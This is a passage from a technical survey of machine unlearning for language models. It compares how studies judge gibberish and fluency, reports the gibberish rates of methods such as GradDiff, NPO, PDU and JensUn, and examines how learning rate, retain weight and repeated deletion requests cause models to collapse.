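Peleg and colleagues used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge. Their gibberish criteria separate incoherent text from factual errors and refusals, so neither a well-formed false statement nor "I am unable to verify this information" counts as gibberish. Repeated tokens do. Consistent with these criteria, the judge found no gibberish in the answers of JensUn++, which learns to refuse forget prompts.

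The narrow definition of gibberish excludes other failures, which need other measures. For example, the NPO model's readable account of a false scandal about a singer was harmful but not gibberish. A gibberish rate doesn't measure whether the text is true, so Peleg and colleagues use the same judge to check separately whether an answer reveals a forgotten fact.

They also ran a user study to compare the judge's verdicts with people's. It concentrated on gibberish, because *Unlearning That Lasts* had already tested this kind of judging on forget and retain questions. The study matters because the original models' low gibberish rates show only that the judge rarely labels normal text as gibberish, not how much broken text it misses.

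Papers that define gibberish differently can report different rates for the same behaviour, so readers need to see each judge's prompt to compare them. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studies models that listen and speak at the same time. Its judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, labels each minute of speech as gibberish or not, using criteria that include word salad, broken fragments and severely malformed syntax. Repetition, off-topic replies and factual errors do not count on their own. Under these rules, a model that keeps repeating one clear sentence could have a gibberish rate of zero, though it would count as broken under Peleg and colleagues' criteria.

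The speech study also had to score silence, which resembles the blank output of some unlearned models. In its separate coherence ratings from 1 to 5, a silent minute gets 1, which lowers the average. Leaving silent minutes out would have made a model that stopped speaking look better than one that stumbled.

*Unlearning That Lasts* checked whether JensUn's "No idea" refusals had spread to retain questions on neighbouring topics. It classed 3.4% of 4,000 answers as refusals and another 0.8% as degenerate repetition of refusal words. About one in five of these unwanted responses was therefore broken text, so counting only refusals or only gibberish would have missed some of them. The combined rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions and 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

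### Scales from 0 to 2, 1 to 5 and 0 to 10

Some studies ask the judge for a grade, which can show that a text is damaged but still readable. These studies use different grading scales and differ in what the judge scores besides fluency.

| Study | Fluency scale | Text rated | Scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP | 0 to 2 | Continuations of up to 50 tokens | Presence of the unlearned concept |
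| Xu and colleagues | 1 to 5 | Answers of up to 128 tokens | Relevance |
| Distinguishable Deletion | 0 to 10 | Answers to questions | Relevance, hallucination and correctness |

*CRISP* (2025) rates text on a three-grade scale adapted from AxBench, a benchmark for methods that steer a model's behaviour. It used Claude Sonnet 4 to write 100 sentence openings on biosecurity and 100 on cybersecurity, which each unlearned model continued under greedy decoding. The scale is easy to apply, but every partly damaged text gets the middle grade. The test also stops at 50 tokens, so it will miss loops that start later.

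Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to grade fluency by clarity, coherence and grammar, and to tolerate small slips. In their prompt's example, an answer that puts pepperoni, mushrooms and onions on a Margherita pizza gets 1 for relevance but 5 for fluency, because fluency is graded separately from truth. They put several models' answers to a question in the same prompt and even asked GPT-4o to "rank" them. This makes the answers easier to compare, but a mediocre answer may look better when the others repeat themselves in loops, so the grades may depend on which methods share the prompt.

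An average grade can also hide how much the answers vary. On KnowUnDo, one NPO model's answers to retain prompts averaged 2.98 for fluency. Every answer might have been a 3, which means "readable" with minor errors on the scale that Xu and colleagues gave to human raters, or about half might have been perfect and half incoherent. These cases call for different remedies, and a yes-or-no gibberish rate would distinguish them. But a gibberish rate doesn't separate clumsy sentences from good ones, so the two measures work best together.

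*Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) scores fluency from 0 to 10, where 0 or 1 means incomprehensible text, 2 or 3 means poor coherence, and 8 or above means excellent grammar and flow. Unlike the relevance scale in Xu and colleagues' study, its relevance scale rewards refusals. An answer that refuses and refers to the question gets 8 to 10, while a relevant answer that does not refuse gets only 2 or 3.

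Xu and colleagues, for example, train models to write vague replacements for the answers they should forget. When asked how fans can reach an invented person, their ReLearn model replied that fans "may explore established communication channels typically associated with such individuals". GPT-4o rated the model's KnowUnDo forget answers 4.10 out of 5 for relevance on average. By the criteria in *Distinguishable Deletion*, this reply would get 2 or 3 out of 10. Both groups of researchers use the word "relevance", but they want models to behave differently after unlearning.

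### Human ratings

Xu and colleagues also had three volunteers rate answers from 1 to 5 for forgetting, relevance and fluency. They removed the models' names and averaged the three scores. For fluency, 1 meant incoherent text with significant errors, 3 meant readable text with minor errors, and 5 meant precise language with clear logic. The gradient-ascent and NPO models used ordinary retain training and SURE, which updates only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. The table also gives accuracy on the general exam MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

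| Model | Forgetting | Relevance | Fluency | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 45.16% | 19.03% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.94 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 44.23% | 18.57% |
| NPO | 4.82 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 44.32% | 17.96% |
| ReLearn | 4.30 | 4.72 | 4.90 | 44.91% | 19.63% |

(The original model's 0.00 for forgetting lies below the scale's stated minimum of 1.)

The volunteers found almost nothing readable in the answers from gradient ascent and NPO, but MMLU fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage. The damage also extended beyond forget prompts. On KnowUnDo, GPT-4o rated the fluency of answers about invented people the models should have remembered at 1.44 under gradient ascent and 2.98 under NPO.

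Gradient ascent had the best forgetting score. A rating of 5 requires an answer to avoid any reference to the sensitive information, and an answer that only repeats "at" does that. The ReLearn model's answers stay close to the question, so they have more chances to mention something private. Raters, whether human or model, therefore need to score fluency as well as forgetting.

People and GPT-4o agreed closely on fluency. For the same versions of gradient ascent, NPO and ReLearn, GPT-4o's averages on forget prompts were 1.01, 1.11 and 4.94 on KnowUnDo and 1.02, 1.25 and 4.76 on TOFU. These were easy cases, though, because almost every answer was either very poor or fluent. The agreement supports using GPT-4o to detect collapse, but it is much weaker evidence that GPT-4o can judge partly damaged answers, such as a normal sentence that ends in a loop. The average of three people's ratings also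 does not show how often they disagreed.

The volunteers gave ReLearn 4.72 for relevance, while GPT-4o gave it 4.10 on KnowUnDo and 3.55 on TOFU. Differences in the instructions may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o's prompt penalises answers that are "vague to the point of being unhelpful", but the human scale reserves a 5 for comprehensive and precise responses, which ReLearn's answers are designed not to be. The volunteers may have given those answers credit for staying on the subject.

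### What each check costs

The classifier is the cheapest option. In Protect AI's tests, it took less than a tenth of a second per short text on an ordinary cloud processor. SUITE has 1,125 forget questions for each of its four topics, so at that speed the classifier could score all 4,500 answers from one model in under eight minutes without a graphics processor.

A language model judge needs far more computing power, or a paid service, and it has to process its prompt along with every answer. The time is still manageable, as Peleg and colleagues report that the whole evaluation of a model on one topic takes about 45 minutes. Other researchers can repeat the measurement with the same model if the judge is open-weight, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted judge.

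At ten seconds per answer, one person would need 12.5 hours to rate the 4,500 answers from a single model, and three people rating every answer would need 37.5 hours in total. Researchers can save most of this time by having people rate only a sample and using those ratings to check the automatic judge. The sample should include many borderline answers, because a random sample from a badly collapsed model would consist mostly of easy cases.

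### One looping answer under every check

The table compares two answers from Xu and colleagues' experiments. The gradient-ascent model's answer is "at" written 128 times. The NPO model's answer is a 25-word sentence that is normal except where it says an invented author "has been nominated for at at the Venezia Beach Literary Festival". The perplexities are published values, the entropies are calculated from the words in each answer, and the other entries come from applying each study's criteria by hand.

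| Check | "at" 128 times | Sentence with a stray "at at" |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.22 | 35.96 |
| N-gram entropy | 0 | 4.5 to 4.6, the maximum for its length |
| Gibberish classifier | Word salad, score near 0 | Mild gibberish or clean |
| Peleg and colleagues' judge | Gibberish | Not gibberish |
| Speech study's judge | Not gibberish for repetition alone | Not gibberish |
| CRISP, 0 to 2 | 0 | 1 |
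| Xu and colleagues, 1 to 5 | 1 | 3 or 4 |
| Distinguishable Deletion, 0 to 10 | 0 or 1 | 6 or 7 |

Perplexity again gives the loop a better score, while the graded scales correctly rank the sentence with the small error above it. N-gram entropy detects the loop but not the small error. Only the speech study's judge has criteria that the loop could meet, though it might still fail a single repeated word as uninterpretable English.

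The classifier could label the sentence mild gibberish or not, and the label has a large effect on the score. If it assigns that label with high probability, the sentence scores almost as badly as the loop, although its only visible fault is the stray "at at". A model that often makes this small mistake could then get the same Forget Fluency as one that has lost the ability to write.

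## How often each family of methods produces gibberish

A fair comparison of gibberish rates needs the same questions, models and judge for every method. SUITE comes closest to this. Peleg and colleagues unlearned its four topics from three models with each of five methods, and a language model judged the answers to the forget questions. The judge labels an answer gibberish if any fragment is incoherent, even if the rest is correct. In a user study with 14 people, the judge disagreed with them on only 4 of 278 answers.

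A method's target for forget prompts might predict how often it produces gibberish. GradDiff and NPO set no target and only make the old answer less likely. RMU aims for a random activation, and PDU aims for equal probabilities on all tokens. JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea", and JensUn++ trains it to refuse in a full sentence. UNDIAL, which *Unlearning That Lasts* classes as distillation-based, sets a full probability distribution for every token of the old answer.

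### SUITE's sequential and joint tests

In the sequential test, Peleg and colleagues unlearned the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship one after another, then tested the final model on all four. The table gives the gibberish rate and the share of facts targeted for unlearning that the model still output, both in percent.

| Method | Target | Llama 3.2 3B: gibberish | Facts revealed | Ministral 3 3B: gibberish | Facts revealed | Qwen3.5 9B: gibberish | Facts revealed |
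|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.4 | 95 | 0.2 | 88 | 0.7 | 89 |
| GradDiff | None | 84.1 | 38 | 94.1 | 6 | 30.2 | 61 |
| NPO | None | 25.3 | 29 | 12.8 | 36 | 30.2 | 5 |
| PDU | Random state | 79.6 | 33 | 58.0 | 15 | 91.8 | 3 |
| JensUn | Fixed answer | 77.2 | 14 | 73.2 | 4 | 91.9 | 2 |
| JensUn++ | Fixed answer | 0.0 | 3 | 0.0 | 3 | 0.0 | 3 |

A high gibberish rate is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the rate is an average over all answers, whereas a fact counts as revealed if any one of its 45 wordings elicits it. After unlearning with GradDiff, Llama 3.2 still gave about seven readable answers per fact on average, and 38% of the facts were revealed.

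Broken answers can also leak information. When asked which biochemistry expert on Apple's board had advised Jobs on his cancer treatment, the PDU model repeated "roche genentech ceo" over and over. The correct answer is Arthur Levinson, who ran Genentech.

JensUn's gibberish rates are high for a different reason. Its model often starts a refusal and then repeats "No no no no" until it reaches the length limit. The judge's instructions list this pattern as gibberish, though a reader might see it as a kind of refusal.

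NPO had the second-lowest gibberish rate on Llama and Ministral, after JensUn++, but it also reduced accuracy on retain questions. Accuracy fell from 53.2% to 43.3% on Llama, the largest loss of the five methods, and from 52.0% to 30.4% on Qwen. The Qwen model also scored 12.5 in comparisons with the original on everyday requests, where 50 means the two are equal.

Peleg and colleagues also ran a joint test, in which they unlearned all four topics at once. The rates changed a great deal.

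| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: gibberish | Facts revealed | Ministral 3 3B: gibberish | Facts revealed | Qwen3.5 9B: gibberish | Facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 32.0 | 38 | 54.7 | 36 | 16.1 | 53 |
| NPO | 8.5 | 35 | 11.0 | 62 | 11.1 | 43 |
| PDU | 56.5 | 62 | 8.7 | 64 | 38.1 | 38 |
| JensUn | 82.5 | 8 | 90.3 | 20 | 88.6 | 4 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 8 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |

Much of the drop in gibberish under joint unlearning came from weaker forgetting. On Ministral, PDU's gibberish rate fell from 58.0% to 8.7%, while the share of facts it revealed rose from 15% to 64%. GradDiff on Llama is the clear exception, because it revealed 38% of the facts in both tests but produced far less gibberish in the joint one. A likely reason for this difference is that each later round of sequential unlearning keeps changing a model that has already lost the earlier topics, without any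 retain questions written for those topics.

The rate of gibberish also varies by topic. In the joint run on Llama, the model trained with NPO wrote gibberish in 25.5% of its answers about the Challenger disaster and 1.5% of those about Britney Spears. Both rates come from the same model after one training run, so an average over four topics depends heavily on which topics the benchmark includes.

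Peleg and colleagues ran these tests on only the five best methods, so five others, including RMU, SimNPO and UNDIAL, have no gibberish rate. They excluded RMU because it removed too little knowledge. Even after RMU training on the full SUITE data for the Challenger topic, the model revealed all 25 facts, each under at least one wording. With SimNPO, the model revealed at least 60% of the facts in every tuning run.

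### OpenUnlearning's ranking and the conflict over NPO

Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and SimNPO came first. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The forgetting score rises as the model loses knowledge of the forget set, and a retrained model gets 0.31. The privacy score measures how closely the model matches a retrained one under attacks that guess whether a text was in the training data. Utility is the harmonic mean of model utility and Forget Fluency.

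| Method | Target | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | None | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | Random state | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | Full distribution | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | Invented answers | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | "I don't know" | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
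| NPO | None | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | "I don't know" | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | None | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Leaving privacy out of the ranking moves GradDiff from last place to first. GradDiff forgets so much that its model no longer resembles a retrained one, and only the privacy score penalises this heavily. Dorna and colleagues therefore warn that the choice of ranking procedure is critical.

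RMU's 0.61 is hard to interpret. It is a harmonic mean of knowledge and fluency, and if both scores are at most 1, neither can be below 0.44. RMU may have lost knowledge, fluency or some of both. The tuning was also coarse, since Dorna and colleagues tried only three layers (6, 11 and 16) and three values of the steering coefficient $c$ (1, 10 and 100). *Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports that a wrong layer alone can greatly change RMU's results, and its own search selected layer 4 with $c = 4.39$. It calls RMU the clearest example of a baseline whose scores are hard to compare across papers.

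The results for NPO conflict. In SUITE's sequential test, a quarter of Llama's answers were gibberish after unlearning with NPO. If the classifier gave a quarter of a model's answers zero and the rest their usual score, fluency would be 0.75 of the original model's, and utility could not exceed 0.86. Dorna and colleagues measured a utility of 0.99.

The rules for choosing settings probably explain much of this. Dorna and colleagues counted fluency when they chose each method's settings, so a setting that produced gibberish on forget prompts lost points. Peleg and colleagues tuned on the Challenger topic alone. They looked for a quality score of at least 40 and little repetition on everyday requests. Among settings with high accuracy on retain questions, they preferred those that revealed under 4% of the facts. Their rule gave no credit for readable answers to forget prompts.

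The benchmarks also differ. TOFU's answers are full sentences whose phrasing recurs throughout the retain set, while SUITE's correct answers are one to four words long and concern events the model learned about in its original training. But the benchmark cannot be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues' NPO model with retain training scored only 1.25 out of 5 for fluency on TOFU's forget prompts.

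Differences in model and metric may both contribute. SUITE's sequential rates for NPO range from 12.8% on Ministral to 30.2% on Qwen. The classifier may also accept a repeated grammatical sentence that the judge would reject. Running SUITE's judge on the NPO answers from OpenUnlearning, whose models are public, would test this directly.

### Other side-by-side comparisons

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, compared methods on TOFU after removing 5% of the authors. Their method, PALU, makes predictions less certain only at the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase, where it pulls the scores of the 5,000 most likely tokens towards a common value. A KL term keeps predictions for ordinary words close to the original model's. The table shows fluency on a scale from 0 to 1 for some of their models.

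| Method | Target | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Retrained | – | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Gradient ascent | None | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| GradDiff | None | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| NPO | None | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| SimNPO | None | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| PDU | Random state | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| PALU | Flat over likely tokens | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Direct preference optimization | Preferred answer | 0.70 | 0.88 |

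On Llama 2, GradDiff and PDU were much less fluent than the other methods. On Llama 3.1, all the methods had fluency scores between 0.80 and 0.88, so a developer who tested only the newer model would see little reason to avoid any of them. PALU had the best forget quality on both models, but SimNPO was more fluent on Llama 2 and direct preference optimization was slightly more fluent on Llama 3.1.

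Gradient ascent looks good here because it hardly forgot anything. On Llama 2, the model it produced still predicted 92% of the tokens in the forget answers correctly, compared with 67% for the retrained model. Ataee and Triantafillou found a more extreme case on MUSE's news articles, where RMU, adaptive RMU and NPO changed the perplexity of two Llama models by no more than about 1%, even on the forget texts. By contrast, NPO had multiplied the perplexity of the forget texts by $10^{31}$ on WMDP. A fluency score should therefore be reported with a forgetting score for the same model.

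In an older comparison, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that methods differ far more in the damage they do to ordinary text. They compared RMU with LLMU, Yao and colleagues' gradient-ascent method with a KL term. They looked for checkpoints that scored below 20% on the forgotten subject, above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on the conversation test MT-Bench. They then measured perplexity on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

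| Model and forgotten subject | Original | RMU | LLMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, biology | 7.9 | 10.3 | 2.13 billion |
| Zephyr, WMDP | 7.9 | 8.5 | 30,300 |
| Llama 3, biology | 13.6 | 38.6 | 2,870 |
| Llama 3, WMDP | 13.6 | 16.5 | 25.7 |

RMU, which uses a random target, left ordinary text mostly intact, while gradient ascent, which has no target, did not. The comparison excludes answers to forget prompts, which are the outputs RMU damages.

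### How well the target predicts the rate

JensUn++ never exceeded 0.1% gibberish in SUITE's six runs, which is strong evidence for training towards a complete sentence. A fixed answer alone is not enough, since JensUn has one too and its gibberish rate never fell below 73.2%. JensUn++ also changes the loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the longer refusal. On TOFU, IdkNLL and IdkDPO kept utilities of 0.93 and 0.95, but IdkNLL's fluency is less impressive because its forgetting score was only 0.08.

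Gibberish rates vary widely among methods without a target. GradDiff's rate ranged from 16.1% to 94.1% over the six runs, and NPO's from 8.5% to 30.2%. NPO's rate was lower than GradDiff's in five runs and equal in the sixth, the sequential run on Qwen. In these runs, whether a method's loss is bounded therefore predicts its gibberish rate better than its lack of a target does.

PDU's gibberish rate ranged from 8.7% to 91.8%, overlapping with the rates for both GradDiff and NPO. The range probably reflects how far training got, since PDU's lowest rate came from the model that revealed the most facts. RMU has no comparable rate.

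One might expect a full distribution to do well, because it specifies what the model should predict at every position. UNDIAL's results are poor, however. It had a utility of 0.78 on TOFU, and in SUITE's tuning runs it revealed at least 68% of the Challenger facts even at a setting that cut accuracy on retain questions to 1.2%. Its target may be part of the problem. UNDIAL takes the original model's logits and subtracts a constant $\beta$ from that of the correct token $y$:

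$$z_{\mathrm{adj}} = z_{\mathrm{orig}} - \beta\,\mathbf{1}_{y}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_y$ is 1 for the token $y$ and 0 for all others. The subtraction applies to grammar words as well as to facts. If the original model gives "of" a probability of 99%, the target is 83% for $\beta = 3$ and 0.4% for $\beta = 10$. Dorna and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 3, 10 and 30. At 10 and 30, a model that matched its target exactly would almost never write "of" there, and would instead use a word that the original model ranked lower.

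## Learning rate, training length and choice of checkpoint

The learning rate sets how far each update moves a model's weights. With AdamW, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by roughly the learning rate at every update, even if the gradient is small. The learning rate times the number of updates therefore roughly limits how far a weight can move. A long run at a low learning rate can damage the model as much as a short run at a high one.

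Papers differ widely in learning rate and number of updates. To remove ten TOFU authors, Zhang and colleagues made about 60 updates at a rate of $10^{-5}$, which limits how far each weight can move to about 0.0006. In their standard runs, Peleg and colleagues made 20 passes over about 450 forget questions, eight at a time, or about 1,100 updates. At $8 \times 10^{-6}$, the rate they chose for NPO on Llama 3.2, the limit is about 0.009, or 15 times as high. Both groups lowered the rate during training, so the real distances are shorter.

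### One topic at several learning rates

Peleg and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 to forget the Challenger disaster with the full SUITE data, trying several learning rates for each method. The table shows the share of targeted facts the model still revealed, its MMLU accuracy, and two scores for its answers to everyday AlpacaEval requests. Entropy is n-gram entropy, which is low when an answer repeats itself. A language model judge scores quality, and 50 means as good as the original model.

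| Method | Learning rate | Facts revealed (%) | MMLU (%) | Entropy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 100 | 58.0 | 752 | – |
| GradDiff | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0 | 56.6 | 743 | 48.4 |
| GradDiff | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0 | 55.7 | 698 | 43.4 |
| NPO | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 44 | 56.2 | 725 | 44.9 |
| NPO | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 16 | 56.0 | 624 | 37.4 |
| NPO | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 16 | 55.0 | 551 | 31.5 |
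| NPO | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 4 | 54.0 | 209 | 9.4 |
| PDU | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 100 | 58.3 | 734 | 49.0 |
| PDU | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 36 | 58.7 | 648 | 39.9 |
| PDU | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 20 | 57.9 | 362 | 21.5 |
| PDU | $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 16 | 56.1 | 292 | 17.7 |
| RMU | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 96 | 57.7 | 739 | 47.0 |
| RMU | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 96 | 50.5 | 732 | 37.4 |
| RMU | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 76 | 23.5 | 566 | 3.6 |
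| UNDIAL | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 100 | 55.9 | 653 | 31.0 |
| UNDIAL | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 100 | 48.3 | 542 | 9.6 |
| UNDIAL | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 68 | 23.4 | 178 | 1.0 |

Raising NPO's learning rate fourfold cut its entropy from 725 to 209 and its quality from 44.9 to 9.4, but MMLU fell by only 2.2 points. Similarly, PDU's quality almost halved when its learning rate rose from $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$, while MMLU fell by less than a point. The most extreme case was PDU on Qwen3.5 at $7 \times 10^{-6}$, which revealed none of the facts and scored 78.8% on MMLU, against 79.8% for the original model, but had a quality of 4.0.

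Between the two lower learning rates in the table, RMU's MMLU score dropped by 7.2 points while entropy barely changed. At the highest rate, RMU ruined the model and still left 76% of the facts accessible. UNDIAL was worse, since even its lowest rate reduced quality to 31.0 and left every fact accessible. Entropy and quality fell with every increase in the rate for all four of these methods, but RMU's damage appeared in quality before entropy.

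Even the quality measure misses some damage, because none of the table's last three columns includes answers to forget prompts. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, GradDiff looks like the best method in the table, since the model reveals no facts and answers everyday questions almost normally. But when Peleg and colleagues tested GradDiff on forget prompts after unlearning all four topics in turn, 84.1% of Llama's answers were gibberish.

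Usable learning rates also differ widely between methods. At $10^{-6}$, GradDiff had removed every fact and PDU had removed none, so a comparison at one shared rate would mostly measure how well that rate suited each method. The right rate also depends on the model. PDU at $2 \times 10^{-6}$ left Ministral 3 with an entropy of 235 and a quality of 9.5, while Llama did much better at a higher rate.

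The training data also matter. With the narrow Challenger data, NPO at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ reduced Llama's entropy to 81 and its MMLU accuracy to 34.7%. With the full data and the same learning rate, the figures were 209 and 54.0%.

### What the retain weight can repair

Peleg and colleagues then fixed NPO's rate at $8 \times 10^{-6}$ and varied the weight on the retain loss.

| Retain weight | Facts revealed (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Entropy | Quality |
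|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 17.8 | 516 | 23.7 |
| 1 | 16 | 33.1 | 624 | 37.4 |
| 3 | 12 | 39.8 | 656 | 41.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 40.9 | 678 | 46.0 |

A higher retain weight improved ordinary writing at every step and hardly affected forgetting. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on TOFU. As they raised the weight from 0 to 5, utility kept rising, but forget quality improved only up to a weight of 2 and then declined. They also point out that AdamW is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. A larger retain weight therefore changes the direction of each update but not its length, so it cannot fully replace a lower learning rate.

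Increasing the weight on the retain loss did not help every method. For RMU, entropy stayed between 739 and 740 as the weight rose from 0.25 to 3. For UNDIAL at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, adding a retain loss with a weight of 1 lowered quality from 9.6 to 2.6, possibly because this rate is too high even for ordinary training on retain questions.

### Why gradient ascent has no good stopping point

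When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to forget two TOFU authors, they scored it after every update. The score peaked at the sixth update. This was about five passes over the data, since the task has only 40 questions and each update uses 32. Adding a retain loss did not delay the peak.

When the task was to forget ten or twenty authors, the model was scored only once per pass, about every 6 or 12 updates. A peak as short as the first one could fall between two checks, so gradient ascent's best forget quality on these larger tasks may have been higher than the recorded values, which never reached 0.05. Even so, the timing of the peak followed no visible pattern, and finding it by forget quality requires a retrained model, which a developer who needs unlearning usually lacks.

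The three-token example suggests why the right stopping point is hard to find. With starting logits of 4, 2 and 0, gradient ascent made "Cairo" more probable than "Kuwait" at the third update. If the model had memorised "Kuwait" more firmly, with a starting logit of 6, this would have taken 16 updates, because the gradient on a well-learned token is small at first. After 16 updates, the loss on "Kuwait" in the original example would have reached about 51. A real forget set contains both firmly and less firmly memorised answers, so any single stopping point is too early for some and far too late for others.

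NPO is less sensitive to the stopping point because its gradient for each answer shrinks as the model unlearns that answer. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, NPO's forget quality rose for several passes over the data and then stayed level.

### Repeated deletion requests

A deployed model may receive many deletion requests over time, and each one adds more training. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ICU-Bench* on models that handle both images and text. They created 1,000 fictitious medical reports and labour contracts, trained two models on them, and then submitted 100 deletion requests in a row, each covering seven people. After every ten requests, a language model judge rated the fluency of short answers from 0 (unreadable) to 2 (natural). The judge ignored factual errors and could give brief answers full marks.

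The table shows the average ratings after selected batches of ten requests. MANU removes neurons associated with the target data, and MMUnlearner is an unlearning method designed for models of this kind.

| Method | Prompts | Batch 1 | Batch 3 | Batch 5 | Batch 7 | Batch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Forget | 1.46 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| GradDiff | Retain | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
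| Gradient ascent, KL term | Forget | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Gradient ascent, KL term | Retain | 1.99 | 1.86 | 1.80 | 1.75 | 1.72 |
| MANU | Forget | 1.60 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| MANU | Retain | 1.70 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| MMUnlearner | Forget | 1.87 | 1.88 | 1.82 | 1.37 | 1.87 |
| MMUnlearner | Retain | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.43 | 1.88 |

Fluency after the first batch was a poor predictor of later fluency. MANU had the second-highest fluency after the first batch, but by the fourth its fluency had fallen to 0.02 on forget prompts and 0.17 on retain prompts. GradDiff's answers to forget prompts stayed fluent for four batches, then deteriorated. With the KL term, answers to forget prompts were mostly broken from the start, but answers to retain prompts stayed fluent.

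Averages over the whole sequence hide these declines. Wang and colleagues report GradDiff's fluency on forget prompts after 100 requests as 0.90, but this is the mean of all ten batches. The final model, which is the one a developer would have, scored 0.13.

The table omits gradient ascent and NPO because both failed too early. LLaVA-1.5, one of the models, scored 69.7% on a general test of questions about images after one unlearning request with gradient ascent, but only 23.0% after ten and 0.7% after twenty. With NPO, it scored 68.8% after one request but had no valid result at ten, because training had become unstable or the model had collapsed.

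NPO's bounded loss offers limited protection when unlearning requests arrive one after another. Each request brings new answers that the model still predicts well, so NPO's weight on them starts near 1 again and the first updates resemble gradient ascent. The version that Wang and colleagues tested also had no retain loss to counter those updates.

### Collapse that further training can undo

A collapsed model may still contain the knowledge it no longer expresses. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested this by training unlearned models briefly on a small amount of text and checking whether their accuracy returned. Let $E(\theta, T)$ be the accuracy of a model with weights $\theta$ on a task $T$. With $\theta_0$ the original weights, $\theta_u$ the weights after unlearning and $\theta_r$ the weights after relearning, the two losses of accuracy are

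$$\Delta_u(T) = E(\theta_0, T) - E(\theta_u, T), \qquad \Delta_r(T) = E(\theta_0, T) - E(\theta_r, T)$$

They call forgetting catastrophic if $\Delta_u$ is large on both the forget and the retain tasks. They call it reversible if $\Delta_r$ on the forget task is close to zero, meaning that relearning has restored what the model lost.

In one experiment with a single unlearning request, researchers unlearned research abstracts and computer code from the open-weight model Yi-6B at four learning rates. With gradient ascent, doubling the rate from $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $6 \times 10^{-6}$ reduced accuracy further on both the forget and retain texts. Accuracy on the forget text fell from 78.9% before unlearning to 65.4% at the lower rate and 58.2% at the higher one, while accuracy on the retain text fell from 65.5% to 54.0% and 49.5%. Training the model on the forget set again often reversed the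 forgetting. For gradient ascent with a KL term, this returned accuracy on the forget text to about 77%.

Xu and colleagues made up to 100 unlearning requests in a row, at learning rates up to $3 \times 10^{-5}$. Some gradient-ascent models lost their accuracy on all text and regained it fully after relearning. Six requests with NPO at the highest rate caused only mild, reversible losses. In other runs the collapse was permanent, and accuracy stayed low on both kinds of text after relearning. The outcome depended on the method, the training settings and the number of requests. Xu and colleagues relate the outcome to how widely unlearning has changed the weights, since small changes near the output can ruin accuracy while leaving the model's internal representations intact.

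These experiments measured accuracy, not fluency, but they are relevant to deciding what to do with a model that writes nonsense. Rewording prompts, storing the weights in fewer bits and putting five examples from the forget set in the prompt failed to recover the lost knowledge from models in reversible collapse. A tester who tried only these methods could mistake the collapse for successful deletion.

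Repairing a collapsed model by training it further on clean text is also risky. Training on retain data or unrelated text recovered the forgotten knowledge, though more slowly than training on the forget set. Returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse and continuing unlearning at a lower learning rate avoids this risk.

### What the selection rule rewards

Dorna and colleagues ran 27 tuning trials per method and kept the trial with the highest harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. For NPO, the trials covered every combination of three learning rates, three retain weights and three values of $\beta$. They did not use privacy scores to choose the trial, because those scores require a retrained model.

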